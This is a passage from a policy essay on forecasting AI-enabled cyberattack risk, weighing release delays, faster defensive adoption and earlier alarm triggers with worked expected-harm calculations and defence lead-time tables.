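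Misreading what a measured success rate covers can make a risk estimate too low or too high. Suppose that 30% of a country's servers are out of date, and that a certain attack always works on those and never on the others. A test on a random sample of servers finds a success rate of 30%, which is the right figure to use because it already reflects the outdated share. An assessor who multiplies it by that share again gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which is far too low. An assessor who takes it for the success rate against up-to-date servers and adds the outdated ones on top gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%, which is too high.

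To avoid both mistakes, the assessor should find out how the experimenters chose the targets. Experts deliberately put flaws in AISI's simulated networks, so success on them does not measure how common such flaws are, and the estimate still needs a separate figure for the exposed share. Counts of real breaches, by contrast, already combine attempts with exposure, so the assessor should multiply them only by the loss.

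An assessor can also double-count release delays. An access lag measured from a closed model's release date excludes any time the developer held the model back, so the assessor can add that time. If the lag is measured from the model's first appearance inside the company, it already includes the delay.

### Delay, faster adoption or an earlier trigger

If the alarm would come too late, policymakers can delay wide access to the ability, speed up the defences, or set the trigger lower. The next table applies one change at a time to the earlier example in which the alarm sounds when a leading model reaches the dangerous level. It again covers the first 36 months of wide availability.

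| Change | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| None | $1.27 billion |
| Wide availability comes 6 months later | $0.91 billion |
| Alarm sounds 6 months earlier | $0.91 billion |
| Defenders reach 90% in 24 months instead of 36 | $0.78 billion |
| Loss per success halves | $0.64 billion |

Delaying access and warning defenders earlier have the same effect here, because both give defenders another 6 months to prepare. Delaying access also postpones the attacks themselves, an effect the table leaves out. The last row shows that remedies such as backups can be about as effective as any of the three.

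Delaying a model's release affects everyone who would have used it, including defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, in its defence against OpenAI's agents. Delay also becomes harder as more developers reach the same level of capability. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones, so it does little to lengthen the access lag. Restricting computing power would go further, but it is a blunt measure. Puri simulated the computing needed for voice-cloning fraud, disinformation and similar campaigns, and found that common academic and business uses of AI need more. A limit low enough to stop these campaigns would therefore also stop many legitimate users.

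A short delay is easier to defend. Toner favours keeping new abilities private for months or years but opposes an indefinite ban, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society time. But a delay does little good unless somebody uses the time. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, makes that more likely.

Of the three, only faster adoption shortens the lead time. It also protects against attackers who use no AI, so most of the money is well spent even if the forecast is wrong. But it is hard to achieve. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, and they list lack of shared awareness, weak institutions and poor international coordination as obstacles. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, observes that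 a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The surge in disclosures of critical flaws in October 2026 strained emergency responders, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the surge to take a long time to level off. Advances in finding flaws may therefore lengthen the lead time for everything else, because the same people have to do the repairs.

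### The cost of acting early

A lower trigger is easy to set, but it will produce more false alarms. Amodei, who takes the risks seriously, makes a version of this objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so laws written then might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules first. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify compulsory testing and letting the government block releases, and he worried that policymakers were at least a year behind.

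The objection is strong against detailed rules for AI models, since a test designed for the wrong danger may be useless. It is weaker against spending on general defences, because reliable backups help a hospital whatever the attack is. But Amodei's own account also shows the risk of waiting. If policy is a year behind and abilities double every six months, models are four times as capable as those the policymakers had in mind.

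More drastic action also imposes a greater burden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses nuclear non-proliferation to illustrate how large that burden can be. Enforcement has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was workable partly because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. A forecast would have to be very reliable to justify comparable measures for AI.

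The first table can be used to estimate how far ahead it is worth acting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the threat will arrive as forecast, and that each 13.5 months of earlier preparation costs an extra $100 million. Moving the alarm from the moment of danger to 13.5 months before would save $0.68 billion if the threat arrives. The expected saving is about $205 million, which is more than the extra cost. Moving the alarm another 13.5 months earlier would save a further $0.23 billion if the threat arrives, or about $68 million in expectation, which is less than the extra cost. In this example, the defenders should start earlier than they would without a forecast, but later than the timing rule requires for full protection.

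A single trigger for all defences is therefore a poor design. Each defence has its own lead time and cost, so the rule gives each a different start date. The triggers below assume an access lag of 9 months, a doubling time of 6 months and invented lead times.

| Defence | Lead time | Latest start, relative to a leading model reaching the dangerous level | Trigger, as a share of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
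| Emergency patches | 6 months | 3 months after | None needed |
| Monitoring and staff training | 18 months | 9 months before | 1/2.8 |
| Replacing old equipment | 36 months | 27 months before | 1/23 |
| Changing an encryption standard | 60 months | 51 months before | 1/362 |

Emergency patches can wait until the danger is visible, so there is little risk of a false alarm. Owners have to decide on the slowest defences when the evidence is weakest. These defences are often expensive, but owners can reduce the cost by upgrading when they would have replaced the equipment anyway, and by buying products whose encryption they can change later. A trigger at 1/362 of the dangerous level is so far below it that hardly anyone could agree when a model had reached the trigger. It would be more sensible to start such work on a fixed date and review the pace as the evidence improves.
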